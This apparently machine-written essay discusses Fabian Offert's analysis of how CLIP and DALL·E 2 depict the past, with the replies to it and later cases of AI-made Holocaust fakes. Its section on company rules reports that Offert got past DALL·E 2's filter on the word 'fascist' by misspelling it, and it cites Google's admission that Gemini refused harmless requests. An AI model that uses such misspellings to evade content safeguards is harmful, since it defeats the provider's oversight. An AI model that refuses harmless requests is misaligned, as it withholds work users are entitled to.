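# Fabian Offert's "On the Concept of History (in Foundation Models)"

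## The models and the idea of history behind the essay, 2021–2022

*On the Concept of History (in Foundation Models)* (2023) is an essay by the media scholar Fabian Offert on how image models represent the past. It examines two OpenAI systems: CLIP, released in 2021, which scores how well an image and a text match, and DALL·E 2, released in 2022, which makes pictures from written prompts. Offert argues that such systems tie each period to the media that recorded it. In his deliberately polemical wording, the recent past is black and white for them and the distant past is marble. He thinks this has political consequences, because a model that shows fascism only in old photographs cannot show what its return would look like.

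Offert works in the digital humanities, a field that uses computing to study culture and, increasingly, studies computing as part of culture. He is an associate professor at UC Santa Barbara, where he directs the Center for the Humanities and Machine Learning. He and Leonardo Impett of the University of Cambridge wrote the book *Vector Media* (2026). Offert's essay came out on May 22, 2023, in a special issue of the journal *IMAGE* on generative imagery (37(1), pp. 121–134). The "foundation models" in its title are very large models that can be used for many different purposes. Researchers at Stanford introduced the term in 2021.

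### How CLIP matches images with text

Most earlier image-recognition models learned from a fixed list of categories. ImageNet, the usual training set, sorts about 14 million images, nearly all photographs, into roughly 22,000 categories. Impett and Offert (2023), in *There Is a Digital Art History*, point out that such a network does not use the category names. Training discards them, and programmers put them back afterward for human readers.

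CLIP has no such list. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million images from the internet, each with its accompanying text. The model consists of two neural networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector, which is a list of hundreds of numbers, and the text encoder turns a caption into a list of the same length. Since the lists have equal length, both kinds of vector fit in one space, the embedding space, and a program can measure how close an image lies to a text. CLIP's measure is cosine similarity:

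$$\cos(v,t)=\frac{v\cdot t}{\|v\|\,\|t\|}$$

The top line multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds the results. The bottom line multiplies their lengths. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the top is 24, each length is 5, and the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. Vectors that point the same way score 1, vectors at right angles score 0, and opposite vectors score −1.

Before training, the positions are arbitrary. Radford and colleagues gave the model batches of N = 32,768 image-text pairs and computed the similarity of every image with every text in the batch. This yields N true pairs and N² − N mismatched ones, more than a billion. Training then adjusts both encoders so that the true pairs score higher than the mismatched ones. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), a book-length survey, writes out the loss (the quantity that training makes as small as it can) for the first image in a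 batch. With $s_{1k}$ for the cosine similarity between image 1 and text k, it is:

$$\ell_1=-\log\frac{\exp(s_{11}/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(s_{1k}/\tau)}$$

The fraction is the share of the total that goes to the right text. The "temperature" τ, which training also adjusts, sets how much a small difference in similarity counts. Suppose there are only two texts and τ is 0.05. If the right text scores 0.30 and the wrong one 0.20, the right text's share is about 0.88. If both score 0.25, its share is 0.5 and the loss is larger. CLIP's full loss also includes the reverse calculation, which uses the right image's share for each text.

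This formula doesn't distinguish between what a picture shows and how it was made. Any visible feature that helps to pick out the right caption lowers the loss. If captions that mention the 1930s mostly accompany gray, grainy photographs, then grayness and grain will help, just as hats and cars will. This makes Offert's thesis technically plausible, though we can't tell from the formula alone how strong the effect is.

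OpenAI designed CLIP for zero-shot labeling, that is, labeling images without further training for the task. It also works as a search engine. A program computes a vector for each image in a collection, computes another for the user's query, and sorts the images by similarity. Here is a collection of three images, with invented scores for two queries:

| Image | "summer" | "submarine" |
|---|---|---|
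| Photograph of a beach | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Painting of a bowl of pears | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Etching of a cathedral | 0.14 | 0.12 |

The search for "summer" returns the beach, then the pears, then the cathedral. The search for "submarine" also returns the beach first, although the collection contains no submarine, because a CLIP search ranks whatever images are there and always returns results unless a programmer adds a cutoff. When Impett and Offert searched the collection of the Museum of Modern Art in New York for *Las Meninas*, a Velázquez painting that hangs in Madrid, they still got a ranked list, which included Richard Hamilton's *Picasso's Meninas* of 1973. Hamilton's work is a good match, while the beach is a bad match for "submarine", but the search presents both in the same way. Somebody who knows what the collection contains has to look at the pictures and judge.

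### How the picture generators use CLIP

CLIP itself makes no pictures. DALL·E 2 does, and Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, describe its design as an inversion of CLIP's image encoder. CLIP's text encoder first turns the caption into a text embedding. A second network, the prior, takes the caption and this embedding and generates a CLIP image embedding, meaning a plausible vector for a picture that would have such a caption. A third network, the decoder, turns the image embedding into a picture. With y for the caption, $z_i$ for the image embedding and x for the picture, the chain is:

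$$P(x\mid y)=P(x\mid z_i,y)\,P(z_i\mid y)$$

The decoder is a diffusion model, trained to remove random noise added to pictures. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise step by step, guided by the embedding. The first version is 64 pixels square, and two further networks enlarge it to 1,024.

Any information in the image embedding can reach the finished picture. To see what the embedding contains, Ramesh and colleagues encoded a picture and then decoded its embedding several times. The new versions of a surrealist painting with a clock in it kept the clock and the surrealist style but changed incidental details, so the embedding contains both subject and style. The team also turned a photograph of a Victorian house into one of a modern house by moving its embedding in the direction given by the difference between the two descriptions. At least in that case,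 period behaved like a direction in the embedding space. The system struggled with "a red cube on top of a blue cube", and the team guessed that a CLIP embedding does not record which color belongs to which object.

Stable Diffusion, an open model that Offert also tried, uses less of CLIP. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, built a diffusion model that works on a compressed version of the picture and receives the prompt through cross-attention layers. A text encoder turns each word or word fragment into a vector, and at each denoising step, every part of the unfinished picture receives a weighted mix of those vectors. The weights depend on how strongly the image features correlate with each text vector, as the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) explains. The 2021 design trained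 the text encoder together with the rest of the system. The first public Stable Diffusion instead used CLIP's already trained text encoder and kept it fixed, according to the *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* by its developers, CompVis. The process does not use CLIP's image encoder or produce a CLIP image embedding.

Offert writes that CLIP largely determines the training of both generators, and he uses their pictures as evidence about CLIP. The generators' designs make that inference less direct. The DALL·E 2 paper describes a larger CLIP than the one OpenAI released in 2021. OpenAI trained it on about 650 million images and trained the prior and decoder on about 250 million of those. It trained the production version of DALL·E 2 for longer, on a larger dataset that it had filtered for aesthetic quality and safety. Stable Diffusion's image-generating network was trained on LAION, a separate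 public collection of captioned images. So a gray 1930s street in a generated picture may come from CLIP, from the generator's own training pictures, or from both.

### A concept of history without a mind

For Offert, a technical object has a concept of history if the past continues to exist for it in some particular way, with omissions and accidents that come from its place in the world. He attributes no intention, agency or subjectivity to the models, and he sets aside what it might be like to be one. He asks whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another when its inputs concern the past. If so, he asks what principles organize them and how these compare with the principles by which people turn the past into history.

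In a footnote, Offert puts the question in technical terms, asking whether such networks learn a world model of historical time or only surface statistics. A world model would be an internal representation of how periods relate to each other, while surface statistics are regularities in what tends to occur with what. Consistent outputs are compatible with either, so Offert can describe a pattern without deciding between them. But this makes consistency a criterion that is rather easy to meet, since a photo app that turned every picture dated before 1950 sepia would also produce consistent outputs about the past. Offert limits the idea to "sufficiently complex" objects but offers no measure of complexity.

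Offert reports that remediation is the organizing principle of CLIP and DALL·E 2. The term, which he takes from Jay Bolter and Richard Grusin's book *Remediation*, means the representation of one medium in another, as when a digital image imitates old film. Offert thinks this matters beyond style because CLIP is also used for search and recommendation, where its regularities affect which pictures people see.

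### Benjamin's two texts

The essay takes its title from *Über den Begriff der Geschichte* ("On the Concept of History") by the German philosopher and critic Walter Benjamin, who died in 1940 while fleeing the Nazis. Benjamin argued that writing history means seizing a memory "as it flashes up at a moment of danger", not establishing how things really were. In an earlier essay, on the work of art in the age of its technical reproducibility, he located film's political potential in the abrupt cut, which shocks viewers into a different way of thinking.

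Offert finds the same structure in both. Insight depends on a sudden moment of immediacy, which somebody must catch and use, for a Marxist cause in Benjamin's case, before the fascists do. Film reproduces by technical means the condition that makes history possible. Offert concludes that history and technology both appear as a specific way of seeing. He calls the similarity "almost trivial", and it is certainly loose, because a film editor can plan a cut but nobody plans a moment of danger in order to remember. But he needs only the weaker conclusion that if the technique of film affects how people grasp the past, the technique of an image model may do so as well, and it is worth finding out how.

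Offert wants to work out the models' own "borderline idiosyncratic" ways of seeing rather than read CLIP through Benjamin. These ways of seeing are, for him, regularities specific to these systems that a theory of film or photography would not predict. He thinks critical AI studies, the humanist study of AI systems, has had less impact than it should because it keeps returning to traditional theoretical frameworks that no longer suffice.

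In an experiment that illustrates this, Impett and Offert collected 10,000 Google Street View images at regular intervals across Paris and used CLIP to score each one against the prompt "A photo of Paris". All of the images show Paris, but the scores were highest in the center, especially around landmarks such as the Arc de Triomphe, and much lower toward the outskirts. The Paris images that scored highest for Los Angeles came from the periphery. CLIP evidently associates the word "Paris" with the landmarks and grand boulevards that fill online pictures of the city.

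Impett and Offert also plotted 1,000 images from the Art Institute of Chicago by their similarity in CLIP to the words "naked" and "nude". The art historian Kenneth Clark had counted works by the Greek sculptor Lysippos among the finest nudes in art, but CLIP scored a bronze after Lysippos as more naked than nude, along with most of the classical male sculptures. The image with the highest score on both words was a photograph by Alfred Stieglitz. They infer that the nude depends on medium for CLIP, and that photography is the privileged medium. One photograph at the top of one sample is weak evidence that photography is privileged, but the sculptures do suggest that the scores depend on an object's material as well as its subject.

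### Surplus remediation

To show what is at stake when AI handles the past, Offert uses the example of Dimensions in Testimony, a project funded by the USC Shoah Foundation. It draws on video interviews with Holocaust survivors and other witnesses to genocide. When a visitor asks a question, language-processing software responds in real time with a passage from the recordings. The face and words are the survivor's, but the software determines the order of the answers and creates the impression of a live conversation. Offert cites a 2022 talk by Todd Presner, who argued that people are no longer central to the making of digital cultural memory, and that testimony once bound to a single human life becomes disembodied. Offert leaves open whether the duty to keep the testimonies accessible justifies such techniques.

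The case leads Offert to a more general question about what, if anything, AI adds to a past that other media have already shaped. He calls this addition surplus remediation. A photograph from 1936 has typically passed through a camera, a print, perhaps a magazine page and finally a scanner before any model processes it. Offert grants that the past only ever reaches anyone through media, but he sets those earlier layers aside to ask whether the past that emerges from a model differs from the past that was already in the data.

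Comparing a model's outputs with its training images would be the direct way to find out. OpenAI released CLIP's code and a trained model but not the 400 million image-text pairs used to train it, so Offert had to work from outputs alone.

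## Offert's experiments with CLIP and DALL·E 2, 2022–2023

Offert studied CLIP's outputs in two ways. In what he calls attribution by proxy, he used CLIP to search a known image collection and examined the results. In generative attribution, he examined pictures made by generators that depend on CLIP. In keeping with his description of the work as "experimental close-readings", he reports only two museum searches and shows three generated pictures.

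### Searching a museum with CLIP

For the searches, Offert used imgs.ai, a search engine for museum collections that he developed with Peter Bell. In *imgs.ai. A Multimodal Search Engine for Digital Art History*, Offert and Bell (2023) explain that the program computes CLIP vectors for a whole collection in advance and stores which images have vectors close together, so most searches take under a second. It ignores the titles, dates and artists' names in the museum's catalog. Users can mark a result as a good or bad example, and the program adjusts the query by adding or subtracting vectors. In one demonstration, Offert and Bell searched the Museum of Modern Art (MoMA) collection for "a photograph by August Sander" and then selected a portrait of two people. The second round of results contained only group portraits by Sander. So CLIP's vectors contain something of how one photographer's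 pictures look, and Offert's thesis depends on this.

Offert's first example is Velázquez's "Las Meninas" (1656), which shows the painter at work on a canvas whose front the viewer can't see. The theorist W.J.T. Mitchell calls it a "metapicture", a picture about pictures. Offert writes that older vision software could count the people in the painting or find the dog, but could not have inferred that it is about pictures. The MoMA search that found Richard Hamilton's version also returned Robert Doisneau's *La Dame Indignée* (1948) and a photograph by Joel Meyerowitz. Offert reads both as explicit plays on representation and on the exchange of looks between people in a picture and people in front of it.

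This may be a sign of conceptual depth, as Offert thinks, but a simpler explanation is that the search favored people near framed pictures. Such a search would also find the Meyerowitz photograph, which Offert and Bell's caption places in the Jeu de Paume, a Paris museum. Offert doesn't report a comparison search, such as "visitors in a museum", that could distinguish between the two explanations.

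A single word can also match images for different reasons. When Impett and Offert searched the same collection for "rhythm", they got sheet music, album covers, audio equipment, regular patterns and images containing letters from the word. The ranking doesn't show why an image matched. imgs.ai has a tool for checking this, a heat map of the image regions that matter most for a query. For "man with turban", the map of a Rembrandt portrait is brightest at the headgear. Offert gives no such maps for his two searches.

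The second search, for "images of the Holocaust", returned some pictures with a historical link to the subject, among them photographs by the U.S. Army Signal Corps, which documented German atrocities. It also returned works with no such link:

- a photograph that Bruce Davidson took in Spain on the set of the war film *Lost Command*
- Aaron Siskind's photograph of volcanic lava, from 1980
- a work that Robert Watts made from stamps in 1963
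- Alexander Slussarev's photograph of several pairs of shoes, from 1995

Offert notes that any of these could pass for an image of Holocaust memory if shown in that context. The shoes are the clearest case, since heaps of victims' shoes are a familiar sight in memorial museums. He concludes that CLIP has learned the visual language of this memory, including its use of metaphor. This reading is reasonable for the shoes but harder to accept for the lava, because almost any dark, desolate picture can suggest catastrophe to a viewer who already knows the query.

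### What the black-and-white results can show

Offert adds that all the results, including those he doesn't name, were black-and-white photographs, which he takes as a sign of a significant limitation in CLIP. His description of the results is slightly inaccurate, because the Metropolitan Museum of Art's page for Watts's *YAMFLUG 5-POST-5* lists the medium as stamps. More seriously, he gives neither the number of results nor the share of black-and-white works in the collection.

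A rough figure for that share is available. *Introduction to the MoMA Collection Using Data Science and Art-History (WIP)*, a preliminary study of the museum's catalog data, counts 34,872 photographs. It also counts 17,011 works listed as gelatin silver prints, the standard black-and-white print of the twentieth century, and 4,839 albumen silver prints, an older process that gives brownish single-color pictures. If all of these are photographs, they make up about 63% of the total, before adding any other monochrome process. With that share, five photographs picked at random would all be monochrome about one time in ten, and ten would be about one time in a hundred:

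$$0.63^{5}\approx 0.10,\qquad 0.63^{10}\approx 0.01$$

So it matters a lot whether Offert looked at five results or fifty. The figure is only a guide, because imgs.ai may not index the whole catalog. The catalog data cover almost 160,000 works, while MoMA's website shows just over 83,000.

The main rival explanation is that most photographs of the Holocaust are black and white, so a search engine that works well should favor black-and-white pictures for this query. Some photographs are in color. The Jewish Museum Frankfurt's *Colour slides from the German ghetto administration in Lodz* describes almost 500 color slides of the Łódź ghetto that turned up in a Viennese antiquarian bookshop in 1987. They mainly show the ghetto's businesses, which produced goods for the German army and private firms. An essay from Centrum Dialogu, an institution in Łódź, calls the slides a selective and false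 image of the ghetto and says that the black-and-white photographs, by contrast, seem to carry historical truth.

People also associate monochrome with the truth about this past, for understandable reasons. This weakens the search as evidence of surplus remediation, because CLIP may have added nothing here. Impett and Offert themselves say that such a search examines the collection and the model together. Black-and-white results from a largely black-and-white collection can't separate the two. A better test would put a color copy and a gray copy of each picture into the collection and measure how much higher the gray copy scores for "images of the Holocaust". If the gray copies scored higher for pictures of shoes and pictures of lava alike, and the difference was smaller for a query about some recent event, CLIP would be using grayness itself as a mark of this past.

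### A parade in 1935

To explore the limitation further, Offert asked the image generator DALL·E 2 for "a color photo of a fascist parade, 1935". OpenAI's filter blocked the word "fascist" and many other political terms, but in October 2022 the request got through a gap that OpenAI has since closed. The picture shows a mass rally in a vaguely Western European city, with smoke rising from a building in the background and red flags standing out against a subdued sepia palette. Offert recognizes the look of early Kodachrome, a color film from the mid-1930s, and compares the picture to the photographer Hugo Jäger's slides of Nazi Germany, which *LIFE* magazine acquired and popularized in the 1960s.

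Offert finds it remarkable that the system imitated an old medium by default, since the prompt never mentioned Kodachrome. The imitation itself doesn't surprise him, because software could already do that by about 2016. When he asked DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion for color photographs of fascist parades from around 1935, the models kept producing images that looked like early Kodachrome, colorized black and white, or some other more or less accurate period technique. He could steer them away from these looks only by adding many specific keywords or negative prompts (lists of things the picture should not contain).

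The picture is in color, so when Offert writes that such models confine fascism to a "black-and-white media prison", the phrase stands for old media in general. The prompt is also ambiguous. Museums and archives often caption photographs with a description, a comma and the year the photograph was taken. A color photo from 1935 ought to look like early color film, so on this reading DALL·E 2 did what Offert asked. His stronger evidence is therefore the difficulty he had in removing that look. But he doesn't list the prompts he tried or report the number of attempts or the success rate, so other researchers can't tell how strong the default was.

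### New content and new media

Offert considers the objection that a model can't be expected to picture the past as alive, since the past survives visually only in the media of its time and people find this hard too. He answers that image generators are otherwise very good at showing things no camera has recorded, such as an astronaut riding a horse on the moon. He therefore distinguishes two kinds of speculation. Semantic speculation changes what a picture shows, which the models do easily. They have difficulty with syntactic speculation, which puts the content into a medium where it doesn't normally appear, as in a picture of a 1935 parade that looks like a phone snapshot from last week. Offert and Bell use the same two terms for museum images, with "semantic" for iconography and "syntactic" for style.

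Offert's example is a cat driving a car. DALL·E 2 easily made a cartoon of this, but a realistic color photograph of the cat driving with its paws on the steering wheel took a great deal of prompt engineering. This describes the generators of 2022 and may not hold for those of 2026. The example is awkward even for 2022, because an astronaut on a horse can come out as a realistic photograph, though no such photograph exists. A cat with its paws on the wheel also requires the generator to put two objects into an exact relation, which was a known weakness of DALL·E 2 in any medium, as with the red and blue cubes.

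Changing a picture's medium could also be quite easy. Ramesh and colleagues turned a photo of a cat into an anime drawing with the same method that modernized the Victorian house. The internet has many photos and anime drawings of cats, but very few sharp digital photographs of 1935. The difficulty Offert found may therefore depend on how rarely a subject and a medium occur together in the training data, and a rare combination of objects could be hard for the same reason. If so, his two kinds of speculation differ only in degree, and the parade is hard to generate because the training data contain almost no examples of what he wanted.

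### Laocoön and Tank Man

The prompts discussed so far describe a kind of scene from a period, and Offert calls them generally historical. He reports a different failure with specifically historical prompts, which name one known event, person or work. In October 2022 he asked DALL·E 2 for "Laocoön and His Sons, between 27 BC and 68 AD". The ancient marble group shows a Trojan priest and his two sons in agony, gripped by serpents, and art historians have treated it as a central work since Winckelmann wrote about it in the eighteenth century. DALL·E 2 produced an image of a serene Black family. For "Tank Man, 1989", the photograph of a lone protester in front of a column of tanks near Tiananmen Square, it produced a soldier looking proudly at a tank.

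Offert's explanation is that a foundation model has to produce some result, however outrageous. He calls such models "contingency machines". The name also fits CLIP searches, such as the one that returned a beach for "submarine". But this requirement explains only why DALL·E 2 produced a picture at all. If it had learned what the Laocoön group looks like, it would still have had to produce a picture, but it would have drawn the statue.

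The wrong results still reflected the wording of the prompts, though Offert speaks of "semantic arbitrarity". "His sons" produced a family, and "tank" and "man" produced a man with a tank. The system seems to have missed the name of a particular work and used the ordinary words in it instead. The Laocoön result also fits badly with Offert's slogan that the distant past is made of marble. It comes from the essay's only prompt about antiquity, and he describes a family, not a statue.

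OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, published in 2022, suggests some reasons why famous images may have been missing. The company used classifiers to remove violent and sexual pictures from the training data. It preferred to remove too much rather than too little, and took out roughly 5% of the dataset, although most of those images did not violate its policy. Photographs of naked men struggling with snakes could well have been among them. The filters also affected subjects that OpenAI had not targeted. Captions with the word "woman" became 14% less frequent, compared with 6% for "man". OpenAI then corrected much of this by giving more weight in training to the kinds of images that the filters had made rarer.

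OpenAI also removed near-duplicates, because earlier versions of the system sometimes copied training pictures exactly. Its researchers generated images for 50,000 captions from the training set and found a few hundred copies. Nearly all were simple vector graphics, and every one had near-duplicates in the data, such as the same clock showing different times. The researchers then used a neural network to find groups of similar images and kept one from each group. This removed almost a quarter of the dataset, and when they repeated the test, they found no copies.

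Iconic photographs exist online in thousands of near-identical versions, so this step may have left DALL·E 2 with very few examples of Tank Man. OpenAI mentions neither Tank Man nor Laocoön, so the link is a guess. If it is right, it may help explain why, as Offert complains, DALL·E 2 can't reproduce historical images without changing their meaning. OpenAI had set out only to prevent the system from reproducing existing images, but a model that learns an event mainly from one famous photograph could easily lose the event along with the photograph.

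### Words that the user did not write

In a footnote, Offert gives a more definite explanation for the Black family in the Laocoön picture. In July 2022, OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* announced a technique to make pictures of people reflect the diversity of the world's population. It applied "at the system level" to prompts that describe a person without stating race or gender, such as "firefighter". In OpenAI's internal evaluation, users were twelve times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds with the technique in place. The company did not say how the technique worked.

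In *A sign that spells*, Offert and Phan (2024) describe how a user, Andy Baio, found out the same day. He entered the unfinished prompt "a sign that spells", and DALL·E 2 returned people holding signs with words such as "woman", "black" and "Asian". Baio concluded that OpenAI was adding such words to some prompts before they reached the model. As Offert and Phan put it, OpenAI fixed the user and left the model as it was. They report that with DALL·E 2's successor, DALL·E 3, ChatGPT rewrites the prompt and shows the user the new version, so that "a lawyer" may become "a young East Asian male lawyer". They attribute the "racially diverse Nazis" that Google's Gemini produced in early 2024 to the same technique, which they argue failed in this case because it erased the historical injustice that made a correction necessary.

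So Offert didn't control the full text of his prompts in the October 2022 experiments. An added word such as "Black" can affect more than skin color, since it may also make the picture look more like a portrait of a living person and less like a statue. The Laocoön picture is therefore poor evidence of how CLIP represents antiquity, and Offert is right to treat corporate policy as a separate influence on the results.

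### CLIP or the generator

In all of these results, including the parade, the picture's look could have come from either CLIP or the generator. OpenAI kept CLIP fixed while training the rest of DALL·E 2, so the generator learned its tendencies separately. Ramesh and colleagues also gave the decoder a second text encoder that reads the caption directly. The words "photo" and "1935" could therefore affect the palette without passing through CLIP.

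The same paper reports a test with a photograph of an apple that had a label reading "iPod" on it. CLIP assigned a probability of 99.98% to "iPod" and 0.02% to "Granny Smith". Yet when the decoder generated new pictures from CLIP's embedding of that photograph, it produced apples with high probability and never an iPod. A picture generated from a CLIP embedding can therefore suggest something quite different from a CLIP search, although both start from the same model.

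Offert found the period look in both DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion, which were trained on different images but both rely on a version of CLIP. This supports his view that CLIP is the cause, but it isn't conclusive, because both sets of training images came from the internet, where pictures of 1935 look old anyway.

Experiments could help separate CLIP's effect from the decoder's. Ramesh and colleagues ran one decoder with the caption alone, with CLIP's text embedding added, and with a generated CLIP image embedding. Running the parade prompt in the same three ways would show whether the Kodachrome look survives without CLIP. For Tank Man, one could encode the real photograph with CLIP and use the decoder to generate an image from the embedding. If that image showed a man in front of tanks, it would mean that CLIP's embedding holds the scene and that DALL·E 2 lost it when generating a picture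 from the prompt. Outsiders couldn't run either test, because OpenAI did not release DALL·E 2's trained networks.

Offert and Phan later wrote that concepts in a model's embedding space are almost always more complex than any single picture generated from them. If they are right, one picture of a parade in Kodachrome colors can show what DALL·E 2 tends to produce, but it may leave out much of what CLIP has learned about 1935.

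## The political argument and the replies to it, 2023–2026

At the end of his essay, Offert draws a political conclusion from these experiments. He argues that models like DALL·E 2 are in a "triple bind":

1. A generally historical prompt, such as a parade in 1935, gives a picture in the media of its period. Offert calls this "syntactic invariability".
2. A specifically historical prompt, such as Tank Man, gives a picture that has lost its event. He calls this "semantic arbitrarity".
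3. Company rules restrict both kinds of prompt.

Offert infers that nobody can use such a model to make the past present, or to call up an event that is already history. In the models' visual world, he writes, fascism "can simply not return", because it is at once censored, confined to old media and erased from the historical record. He concludes that AI adds nothing to the past and "forecloses a political potential". The claim that AI adds nothing doesn't fit his own results, since DALL·E 2 added something when it turned the Laocoön group into a serene family.

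### What Benjamin would lose

For Benjamin, the past matters politically when somebody recognizes it in a present danger. In *Photography at a Standstill*, Geoff Cox (2024), who works on image politics at London South Bank University, begins a reply to Offert with Benjamin's fullest statement of this idea, which describes an image as the place where "what has been comes together in a flash with the now". Benjamin set this against historicism, which treats history as a steady sequence of events. In the 1940 text that gave Offert his title, Benjamin also criticized people who were amazed that fascism was "still" possible in the twentieth century. He thought their amazement came from a mistaken belief in progress.

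An image generator that showed fascism only in the style of old film would encourage the same belief. Someone who learned what fascism looks like from these images might watch for sepia and red banners, and miss a movement whose rallies people film on their phones.

### From a default to an impossibility

Offert's wording gets stronger as the essay goes on. When he reports the experiments, he calls avoiding the period look "difficult to impossible" and describes a "strong default" that heavy prompting can overcome. In the conclusion, he writes that the past is "eternally tied to a specific medium". His evidence supports only the claim that there is a default. A default could still matter politically, because few users will put much effort into negative prompts, but a better prompt or a later model can undo it.

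The date in the prompt is also a problem. Offert asked for parades in or around 1935, but a return of fascism would mean a parade in 2022, and he doesn't report asking for one. He could have done so in Stable Diffusion, which had no filter on the word "fascist". His claim would be much stronger if "a fascist parade, 2022" had also come out in Kodachrome colors.

Old-looking pictures would not necessarily prevent the recognition Benjamin describes either, since it needs a past, a present and somebody who connects them. A person who sees a photograph of a 1935 rally on the day of a similar march may be struck by it because it is old. If the photograph looked as if it had been taken last week, nothing in it would mark the rally as past, and the person might miss the connection. Much depends on what people do with a picture, and Cox points out that they have reproduced and re-enacted Tank Man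 so often that its stillness has become a form of protest in itself.

Cox nevertheless agrees with Offert that generative AI forecloses political potential. Cox sees a kind of technological determinism in the way these systems fuse period and medium, but adds that their outputs are probabilistic. Cox also prompted Stable Diffusion with "Tank Man, 1989" and got a seemingly uninterested person walking past a tank. OpenAI's policies don't apply to that model, so they can't fully explain why the event disappears, though a single picture isn't enough to identify the other reasons.

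Cox concludes that generative AI has no concept of history, only statistics without any political foundation. This departs from Offert, though Cox doesn't remark on it. Under Offert's definition, a system without a mind could have a concept of history as long as its outputs about the past were consistent. The two could therefore disagree on this point even if they agreed about every picture.

### Company rules since DALL·E 2

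OpenAI's 2022 filter was easy to evade. Offert generated his image of a parade by misspelling the forbidden word "fascist" as "facist". Companies have since changed both what they forbid and how they enforce it.

Google's Gemini showed that a company's policy can change how a model depicts the past as well as block such depictions. In February 2024, users who asked for German soldiers of the Nazi era got racially diverse groups, and MobileSyrup reported similar results for the Founding Fathers of the United States. On February 23, three weeks after the launch, Google senior vice president Raghavan (2024) announced in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that the company had paused generating images of people. Raghavan gave two causes, quoted in Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity*: Google's attempt to make the people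 in Gemini's pictures more diverse "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", and the model had become so cautious that it refused harmless requests.

The episode supports Offert's view that corporate policy shapes the past that users see, but not the idea that fascism is missing from that past, because Gemini did produce the soldiers. The public noticed the mistake at once because most people know roughly what a German soldier of 1943 looked like, but a similar mistake about a less familiar army could have gone unnoticed.

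OpenAI relaxed its rules a year later. Its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card*, dated March 25, 2025, introduced an image generator built into GPT-4o. This generator takes a different approach from the DALL·E series, so Offert's findings about generators that depend on CLIP don't automatically apply to it. According to TechCrunch, OpenAI now allowed "hateful symbols" such as swastikas in educational or neutral contexts, provided that the pictures don't "clearly praise or endorse extremist agendas". It also stopped deciding which people ChatGPT may depict and instead let people opt out, which matters for historical prompts that name a person.

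Enforcement, meanwhile, has become more thorough. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* describes classifiers that screen the request and any uploaded pictures, and then a check of the finished image before the user sees it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes safeguards built on the same foundation. A misspelled word may get past a text filter, but it doesn't affect a check of the image itself.

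Offert's claim that "we cannot talk about it" because of censorship therefore no longer describes OpenAI's published rules. Those rules now depend on an image's purpose, which is hard to judge from the picture. A realistic image of a fascist parade could illustrate a history lesson or advertise a movement. Other companies have different rules. The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* reports that xAI's Grok 3 placed almost no restrictions on images. Because particular companies choose what to censor and revise those choices, censorship can't support a conclusion about foundation models in general.

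### False photographs of the Holocaust

Offert worried that old media make fascism seem safely distant. Since 2025, Holocaust memorials have faced nearly the opposite danger, in which people mistake invented pictures for records of the past.

A Facebook page called "90's History" copied names, dates and other biographical details from the Auschwitz Memorial's posts and put AI-generated portraits beside them. In a statement quoted in PetaPixel's *Auschwitz Museum Asks Facebook Page to Stop Making AI Pictures* (2025), the Memorial called the portraits "digital inventions, often stylized or sanitized". Meta replied that the posts did not violate its policies, according to Jewish News' *Disgust at fake AI Holocaust victim images on social media*. Other pages invented victims as well as portraits. One widely shared picture showed a curly-haired girl on a tricycle and identified her as Hannelore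 Kaufmann, aged 13, from Berlin. AFP found that no such victim existed, in a report CP24 published as *Incredibly offensive Holocaust AI fakes spark alarm* (2025).

On January 13, 2026, the memorials at Bergen-Belsen, Buchenwald, Dachau and other former camps signed an open letter with archives and museums, Gedenkstätten Hamburg's *Consistent Action Against AI-generated Holocaust Distortions on Social Media Platforms* (2026). The letter describes invented scenes of prisoners reuniting with their liberators and children crying behind barbed wire. Some people post these scenes for advertising money, while others want to blur the facts or swap the roles of victim and perpetrator. In CBS News' *As world marks International Holocaust Remembrance Day, concern over "AI slop* (2026), Jens-Christian Wagner, who directs the foundation that runs the Buchenwald and Mittelbau-Dora memorials, gave a political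 example, pictures of well-fed prisoners meant to suggest that the camps weren't so bad. The historian Iris Groschek, who works at the Hamburg memorials, said that some sites were getting a new example every minute.

The signatories also write that users increasingly question authentic documents. They give no measurements, but the mechanism is plausible, because someone fooled by one fake historical photograph has reason to distrust the next. A model that reproduces the look of old photographs well would then undermine the evidence of fascism's crimes, even without censorship.

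The letter's demands concern platforms rather than image models. The memorials want platforms to search for such content themselves, let users report it as misinformation, label everything generated by AI, stop offending accounts from earning advertising money, and work with experts on detection. The memorials say they don't oppose AI in historical education. A portrait that is harmless in a classroom exercise could be a forgery if published under a real victim's name, so the caption and the place of publication matter at least as much as the style.

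Weinstock (2025), in *Those aren't your memories*, collects cases that suggest the period look itself has an effect. In one, a Reddit user posted pictures of a "Blue Plague" in 1970s Russia, with blurry aerial views and men in yellow protective suits. They were labeled as AI images, but Weinstock finds that they stick in the memory because they resemble real photographs from Chernobyl. Weinstock also describes a 2002 experiment in which Kimberley Wade and other psychologists edited a childhood photograph to show a balloon ride that had never happened. After three meetings, half of the participants described the ride in detail. The experiment shows that a false photograph can produce false memories, but the participants had good reason to trust a picture from their own family, and the researchers didn't compare old-looking pictures with new-looking ones.

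Another of Weinstock's examples complicates Offert's claim that the models can't make the past present. In early 2024, a Facebook page published a generated image of the Wright brothers as two handsome young men smiling cheekily in front of a glider. The real portraits show two serious men. The image imitates an old photograph, but the faces suit the tastes of social media users. In a sense this makes the past present, but without the danger or insight that Benjamin had in mind.

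### Meyer on nostalgia

Roland Meyer, a media scholar in Zurich, starts from similar observations but reaches a different view of fascism. Meyer's *Plattformrealismus* (2025) doesn't cite Offert's essay, so it is a parallel argument and not a reply. Meyer calls AI image generation structurally nostalgic because it can only make new pictures out of existing ones and always imitates an older medium, such as a pencil drawing, a Polaroid or a video game.

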